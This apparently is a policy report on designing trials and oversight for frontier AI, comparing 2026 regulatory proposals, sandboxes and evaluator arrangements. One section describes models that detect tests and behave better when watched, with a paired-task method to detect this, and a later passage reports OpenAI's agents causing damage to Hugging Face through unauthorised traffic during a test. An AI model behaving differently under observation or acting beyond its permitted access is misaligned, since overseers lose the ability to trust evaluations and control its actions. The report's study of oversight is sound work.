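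Effort is a problem in AI trials too. CGD suggests that the quality of the team delivering an AI tool may affect the results more than the choice of tool. Alder's agent might do well in a trial mainly because Alder's best engineers set it up.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug or a letter, some AI systems can undermine a trial by behaving differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues say models now do this more often. An obviously invented company name or an overly convenient opportunity to cheat might reveal the test.

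Suppose an agent leaks passwords in a share *m* of ordinary sessions, but recognises a share *r* of test sessions as tests and never leaks in those. The testers will observe a leak rate of (1 − *r*)*m*. If *r* is 0.9, Alder can learn about ordinary use from only 2,000 of 20,000 clean test sessions, and the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 1.5 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. If the agent recognises every test, Alder can learn nothing from a perfect record about the leak rate in ordinary use.

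Alder could check for this by giving the agent pairs of almost identical tasks and adding signs of a test to one task in each pair, chosen at random. If the agent behaves better when the signs are present, Alder should trust its laboratory results less. If there is no difference, Alder can be somewhat more confident in them, although the agent might be recognizing tests from a clue that nobody thought to vary.

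Using real customers' sessions is the best protection against a model recognizing that it is being tested, because the work is genuine. Next best are tests built from real work, such as OpenAI's simulation of Astra on its staff's programming tasks. Even then, the model might recognize a test from obvious monitoring. Opower had less of this problem because its households generally didn't know that anyone was studying them.

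### Choosing better sites

Choosing sites at random is the most reliable way to make them representative. The average result from ten randomly chosen Opower sites would typically have differed from the average for all 111 by about 0.14 percentage points, whereas the average for the actual first ten differed by about 0.36. Allcott also tried to correct statistically for differences between utilities, but the correction was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites and did worse than random selection even with more.

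To copy this, Alder would list the kinds of firm likely to use the agent, group them by size, industry and security skill, and draw some from each group. It would then have to persuade reluctant firms to take part. For an evaluation of American job training in the 1980s, researchers approached 200 training sites and only 16 agreed. Alder could offer free use and extra support, but only a government could compel firms to join. If a government did compel them, it should choose firms by public lottery so that ministers could not pick favourites.

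Choosing firms at random is a bad way to begin if the agent might do serious damage. Alder should first choose firms with good backups and treat their results as a best case. Once it has ruled out the worst problems, it can add firms chosen for their differences, including some with weak security.

To make trials more realistic, CGD also recommends adding a third group to the usual two, an idea it credits to the economist John List. This group would get the version that people could use on a large scale, which might mean a cheaper model, or an ordinary official in place of a specialist. Alder could give one group the agent with help from its engineers and another the agent with normal customer support. Comparing the two would show how much of the benefit came from the engineers. Any developer could do this without needing permission.

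### Using one protocol and publishing every result

To combine results from several developers, researchers need a common protocol that defines who is eligible, what counts as a leak, how long follow-up lasts and which version of the system people used. CGD would also have researchers record costs and any extra training of the model. Developers could agree on a protocol through the Frontier Model Forum, or a public body such as CAISSI could write one. CGD also mentions clinical trial networks, which could make trials faster and more efficient. With a standing network of hospitals or software firms, Alder would not have to find new sites for every trial.

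Registration makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial or change its main measure afterwards. Economists already have public registries, and CGD finds that AI trials are on track to make up about one in five new entries in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. CGD proposes that researchers post results before they write a paper. It also proposes a separate registry for pilots that went no further, with prizes for verified entries.

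A prize may appeal to an academic but is unlikely to persuade a company to disclose that its agent failed. Regulators and large customers could do more by refusing to consider evidence from unregistered trials. Funders could make registration a condition of their grants. According to CGD, Anthropic has committed $200 million to large randomised trials, not all of them about AI, so it could set this condition itself.

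A registry shows which results are missing but doesn't ensure that they are published. A regulator with the necessary legal power could require publication of the main result, whether or not it is favorable, within three months of a trial's end. A developer could also give its independent evaluator a contractual right to publish. If the details would help attackers, the evaluator could publish the result and withhold the method. Null results should include their margins of error, which can be wide, as in Hong's biology trial.

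### Repeating trials after updates

A developer can't repeat an 11-month trial after every major update, but it could keep a standing panel of randomly chosen customers, give each update to half of them first, and measure the same few outcomes every time. The developer would have to run the panel, because it controls the versions, but an independent evaluator could choose the members and hold the results. A regulator could decide which updates are big enough to require this.

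After several updates, the panel would show which findings last. If human approval prevents about the same share of security flaws with four successive agents, it will probably work about as well with the fifth. If the share varies widely from agent to agent, the fifth needs its own trial. How to design trials whose results carry over from one model to another is, in CGD's view, an open question, and CGD expects this to be hardest when a model gains a surprising new ability.

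Some trials can be repeated quickly. CGD cites one in Sierra Leone, where Fab AI, working with Google DeepMind, tested guided learning with AI on more than 1,700 mathematics pupils. The trial lasted eight weeks and measured a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, which CGD considers large. It was too short to show whether the gain would last, but a team independent of Google could repeat it within a school term.

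Repeated trials would also let developers check their forecasts. Alder could compare the leak rate in each preview with the rate after general release. If the rate after release was usually three times the preview rate, Alder should triple the estimate from its next preview before deciding whether to release the system generally. One company might need years to learn its own ratio. An authority that collected the figures from every developer could estimate a typical ratio much sooner.

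## Who would run and judge the trials under current proposals?

Between June and October 2026, AI companies, members of Congress and outside researchers put forward rival plans for testing frontier models. Nearly all call for someone outside the developer to examine a model. They differ on who should pay the examiner and whether the developer may ignore the verdict.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, two days before the Commerce Department's directive led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The framework proposes a law, mainly for the United States. The law would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would address four risks: biological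 weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

The developer would run its own tests, publish the results when it released a materially more capable model, and report on its overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the full risk report, examine the developer's most capable models, question the company and publish a review. Apart from confidential information, the evaluator could publish almost anything, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review.

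With six months between reviews, an evaluator who reviewed OpenAI's report in July might not publish a view on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra until January, when both would already be on sale. Anthropic accepts that the reports may have to become more frequent if progress accelerates.

The framework leaves legislators to choose how much power the government should have. In one option, an agency could act if it found any of these violations:

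- The developer had not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could require the agency to go to court first, with temporary orders for emergencies. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

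That last restriction could prevent the agency from acting when it needs to, though it is easy to see why a developer would want it after the suspension of Fable 5. If CAISI's testers discovered a serious jailbreak that the evaluator had missed, the agency could not act on their finding alone. It would have to persuade the evaluator to change its review or show that the review was inadequate. A better rule would let the agency act on its own tests but require it to defend them in court within days.

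The framework does not require staged deployment. The duty to publish a system card begins when a developer gives a model "general access", so the developer could choose to run a preview like Project Glasswing first.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. It would make CAISI's evaluation before release compulsory, unlike the process in Trump's executive order, and would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the system without the evaluation.

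*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with them. CAISI has a small budget and could easily fall behind.

A drug company may begin its first trial on people if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days. Treating silence as consent works there because the trial is a small step and the FDA can still halt it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the next step could be general release, and CAISI could not veto it. A developer could gain by answering CAISI's questions slowly. Congress could remove that incentive by pausing the review period whenever CAISI is waiting for information.

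Khan finds other gaps. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although several of its provisions depend on the term. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and CAISI would develop one with the companies it evaluates. The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass. The blueprint would also replace state laws on the same risks, which could leave a gap if Congress overrode those laws before the federal tests were ready.

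Khan also questions whether the United States needs a new industry of private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, and government staff might assess them sooner and more independently. The government would have to hire people who can do the work, but so would any private assessor.

An evaluator without a veto can still influence a release if it publishes a warning before customers sign up. To do this, CAISI would have to start publishing its research again.

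### The industry's own regulator

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator. The AI companies would provide most of the money, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board. Developers would at first volunteer to submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber and biological abilities and of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, models "would be required to pass" before release in the American market, according to his text, quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

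The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* adds that the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories. It would update its tests every quarter at first and eventually write tests that developers could not see in advance. Developers would work with it to fix critical weaknesses found after release. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

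Hassabis wants the rules to cover open and foreign models too. But as TechCentral notes, he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

FINRA has power over brokers because American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join it. An AI company that disliked a voluntary body's verdict could leave and keep selling. The plan therefore depends on its later step, which makes passing the tests compulsory. Someone would have to decide when the tests were good enough to be compulsory, and the companies paying for the body might prefer to delay that decision.

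In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding with the way companies paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi advised NIST on AI, so both know the agencies that would be involved. The three propose that neutral donors or governments pay for writing the standards, companies pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a public-interest record carry out the evaluations. Each company would promise money and access together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

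They also worry that a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies. They would certify a developer's continuing tests and monitoring instead of one model's score on one day, because models change so often. This would suit staged deployment better than a single review 30 days before release.

The industry body had backing but was still a plan in late September. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar proposal in July. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report naming the body. Hassabis had hoped to have it running by the end of the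 year. He gave up running Google's AI work in August but is still Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Competitors that agree to delay their products may also break competition law. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley rejected both an antitrust exemption for AI companies and any role for them in writing the rules.

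### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would instead create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department's laboratories already handle classified work on nuclear weapons, so they have the secure computers and cleared scientists that a private evaluator would lack.

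A developer that trained a system with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights. If it deployed the system without complying, it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill requires only participation for release and sets no standard that the system must meet. Within about a year, the department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of regulation to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

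The bill is therefore partly an experiment in how to regulate. Because Congress would authorise the experiment, the department would avoid the objection that defeated the SEC's fee pilot. The weakness is that a developer could take part, do badly and still release the system while Congress considered the report.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that under the bill, a new Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security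 could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would work for a hosted model but not for copies of open weights.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote. Two weeks later, wider talks between the parties had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

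They will do so in a different Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join all 56 Democrats.

Bipartisan legislation would be difficult but possible. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The Democrat John Hickenlooper said strong requirements for outside evaluation were a priority. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

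### Approval in the style of the FDA

Several of these plans resemble the FDA less than their supporters and critics suggest. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines "approval regulation" as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. OpenAI's blueprint and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill do not meet this definition, because neither gives the tester a veto. The body Hassabis proposes would meet it once developers had to pass its tests.

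The veto also improves the tests. A company that needs a regulator's permission has reason to do more research and to use methods the regulator trusts. A tester that can only advise has much less influence over what the company measures.

Carpenter and Ezell then ask whether frontier AI meets the conditions that make this system work for drugs:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that other companies can retrain or connect to new tools |
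| Known companies | Each drug has a sponsor responsible for its application | The main developers are known, but many others deploy or alter their models |
| Measurable risks | Doctors know many likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate their frequency | Some harms have no reliable probability, and others have not occurred to anyone |
| Visible tests | Companies register trials and involve outside doctors and statisticians | Developers test in private and keep uneven records |
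| Visible development | A company can seldom sell a new drug widely in secret | Large training runs need data centres that an authority could detect, but cheaper or foreign ones may escape |

The industry's structure is the best fit. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a regulator may have to watch only a few companies. That could change if better methods let small groups build equally capable models.

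Carpenter and Ezell consider the difference in evidence perhaps the most important obstacle to applying the FDA's approach to AI. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but a thousand companies may use the same AI model with different instructions, tools and safeguards. There may also be no precedent from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

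Approval at release can also come too late. Unlike a failed drug sitting on a shelf, a model can do damage before release if somebody steals it. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this concern, since OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. A regulator might need to approve the most dangerous systems before training or internal use, as well as before release.

Even the FDA struggles to get companies to complete every study they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research. An AI law that let developers release a system on the promise of later studies would need a penalty for not doing them, such as an automatic return to the previous stage.

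Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. The United States began regulating drugs in 1906 with the power to remove them from sale and later added the power to veto them before sale. Europe started with looser drug rules and moved towards the American ones, so different approaches do not always lead to a race to the bottom. Governments could similarly begin with reporting duties for AI and learn enough to justify stronger powers. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the danger that the first serious failure may be too severe to treat as a lesson.

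### Chilson's objections

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, rejects pre-release approval altogether. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, he responds to Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, who had said the administration might allow advanced models to be released only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. The White House soon softened that remark.

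Chilson's main objection is delay. He cites estimates that thousands of Americans a year died while they waited for beta blockers, a class of heart drugs already available in Europe. He argues that a delayed AI model could hold back progress across the economy, because people use it for everything from reading medical scans to finding software flaws. Models are also released and replaced within 10 to 15 months, while a drug takes about 10 to 15 years to develop.

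A 30-day review would take up 7% to 10% of such a model's life. That delay matters, but it is much smaller than Chilson's comparison with drugs implies. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments beforehand, not from the regulator's decision. In a staged deployment, many customers could use the system during those experiments. Chilson himself thinks it is reasonable for cybersecurity defenders to get powerful tools early.

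His objection is much stronger against the phrase "proven safe", because even a million clean sessions could not prove that Alder's agent would never leak a password. A law would have to set an acceptable level of risk and a deadline for the regulator's decision. Otherwise, an anxious official could demand more tests indefinitely.

Chilson also argues that approval favours large companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand long delays. The plans from Anthropic and Hassabis address this by exempting small developers. But Khan warns that compulsory tests and audits would impose costs on any start-up that reached the frontier. Public funding for a start-up's first evaluation would reduce those costs.

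Exemptions also create a gap, because Anthropic's thresholds would exclude a company with little revenue and a modest research budget even if it trained a dangerous model and published the weights. The framework suggests adding a threshold based on a model's abilities as training becomes cheaper. That would cover such a company, but the company would have to test its model to learn that the law applied.

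Chilson says that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech looks like unconstitutional censorship in advance. A rule about whether an agent may attack computers would be easier to defend than one about what a chatbot may say. A single review of a general-purpose model would cover both, so the legality of such a review is uncertain.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Even a regulator with a veto will make bad decisions if it relies on a friendly evaluator. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding and most lenient evaluator.

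Suppose five evaluators have different chances of wrongly passing a dangerous model: 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. If an agency assigns one at random, the chance of a wrong pass is 20%. If the developer knows them well and picks the most lenient, it is 50%. If the agency excludes the worst evaluator and chooses at random from the rest, it is 12.5%. Under the framework, agencies would similarly rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random when the stakes are high.

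Random assignment does not help if every evaluator fears losing future work, so the framework also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, disclosing their financial ties and making their staff wait before taking jobs with developers.

A large trial in India tested a similar combination. Factories in Gujarat usually chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and those auditors often reported that a factory met the limit when it did not. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator and 473 factories for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of these factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

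Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution. It is unclear from the trial how much each change contributed, because the regulator introduced most of them together. AI evaluators have a harder job than these auditors, because a second team can remeasure a factory's smoke but may not agree with the first on what counts as a safe model. The second team could still repeat the same attacks on the same version of the model and publish any difference in the results.

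### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Such access would let evaluators see internal deployment, training and early warnings that they would miss in a test shortly before release.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, welcome the promise but argue that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately block the bank's actions. In October they could find no AI laboratory that had described who outside the company could block its actions.

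They propose an independent team inside each laboratory, paid from a pooled fund. If its concerns went unanswered, it would take them to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. It could stop three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of ability;
- letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment.

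The person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, who therefore could not dismiss him for using it. The laboratory would say in advance which checks it had to finish before each major step. The supervisor would record how long the system took to build and how long the checks took. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to use these times to see whether a laboratory keeps starting new systems before it has dealt with what it learned from the last one. They don't treat either time as a measure of safety.

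The attack on Hugging Face supports their emphasis on time. OpenAI's engineers, who had an employee's access, noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Outside evaluators with the same access might also have missed that significance unless someone had given them the time and duty to investigate.

A laboratory could give a supervisor this power by contract, without waiting for Congress. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the New York clearing house. Before the United States had a central bank, its member banks inspected one another and expelled those that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues think contracts like this would eventually need a law behind them, because a laboratory might refuse to renew and its competitors might never sign. For now they ask only that each laboratory publish who can say no, who checks the decision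 and how long the checks take.

Strong powers also achieve little if nobody uses them. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but it never used its strongest measure. A supervisor at an AI company should therefore practise stopping AI systems before an emergency, for example by pausing a group of internal agents for an hour and checking that they have stopped.

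The White House accord of September does not go as far. Besides hiring auditors, its signatories are to announce by 31 December a timetable for technical controls that keep models from entering digital systems unexpectedly, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik International in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits companies to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

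### Europe's supervised tests

Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to provide at least one *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company tests a new AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The company and the authority agree on a plan first. If a serious risk appears and they cannot reduce it, the authority can suspend or end the test.

A company that follows the plan in good faith pays no administrative fine for breaking the Act during the test, but is still liable for harm to others. After the test, the authority writes a report that the company can use to help show that its system complies with the law. The public may read the report only if both the company and the authority agree, so failures will probably be harder to find than successes.

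Article 60 allows tests in real conditions outside a sandbox. The company sends a plan to the national authority and may usually begin if it hears nothing for 30 days. It must then meet several conditions:

- The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- Participants give informed consent and can leave at any time without a reason. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement.
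- Qualified people oversee the test.
- People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- After a serious incident, the company fixes the problem, suspends the test or ends it, and it has a procedure for promptly recalling the system.

The reversibility requirement works well for a system that ranks job applicants, because the employer can keep every application and have a person rank them again. It works much less well for an agent with internet access, which could leak a password that nobody can take back. Under a similar rule, Alder would have to remove its agent's internet access or test the agent in a closed environment.

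Consent protects only the people who take part. A rule for frontier agents would also have to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, for instance by limiting the systems an agent can reach.

Article 57 is open to innovative AI systems in general, while Article 60, as the EU adopted it in 2024, covers the "high-risk" uses in a list that includes hiring, education, credit and border control. Being powerful does not by itself bring a general-purpose model under Article 60, and Alder's coding agent probably wouldn't fall under it either. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models allow the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine providers that refuse.

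Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The amendments also gave member states more time to get their sandboxes running, which was originally required by August 2026. European governments will therefore have little experience of these trials to share with American legislators in early 2027.

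### Britain's financial sandbox

In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a sandbox in which companies could try new financial products on a limited number of real customers. The FCA chose the companies and agreed safeguards with each one.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) records 146 applications to the first two rounds. The FCA accepted 50 companies, and 41 of them went on to test. About 90% of those that completed a test in the first round continued towards a wider launch. That might mean that the tests helped, that the FCA had picked promising companies, or that the tests were too lenient to screen companies out.

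In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison, between companies already in the sandbox and those that joined in later rounds. Entering the sandbox increased the capital a company raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any by about 50%. The sandbox seems to have reassured investors about young companies they knew little about.

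These results partly address Chilson's worry about start-ups, since supervision may help a small company raise money, but they don't show whether customers suffered less harm. A regulator opening an AI sandbox should therefore record harms from the start, both among participants and in a comparison group. Otherwise, after eight years, it too may have evidence mainly about investment.

### The plans compared

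| Plan | Who tests | Who judges | Who can stop a release | What can happen after release | How access widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Developer, then an independent evaluator | Evaluator; an agency reviews the reports | An agency or court, in some options | Restrictions in extreme cases | No required stages |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer and CAISI | CAISI; a yearly auditor checks compliance | Only the developer | Liability for severe harm | One evaluation with a deadline |
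| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies | The body | Only the developer at first; later the body | Developers and the body work on repairs | One review of up to 30 days |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Energy Department, which advises Congress | No veto over a developer that takes part | Daily fines for not complying | One testing programme, with no pass mark |
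| September pledges | Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators | Only the developer | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Supervisor's team | Supervisor, with appeal to an independent body | Supervisor | Supervisor can stop agents working outside a test environment | Checks before each major step |
| EU sandbox, Article 57 | Company, under supervision | National authority | The authority can end the test | Other parts of the AI Act apply | A limited test before sale |
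| EU real-world test, Article 60 | Company | National authority | The authority can refuse or end the test | The company must be able to recall the test system | Six months, with one extension |
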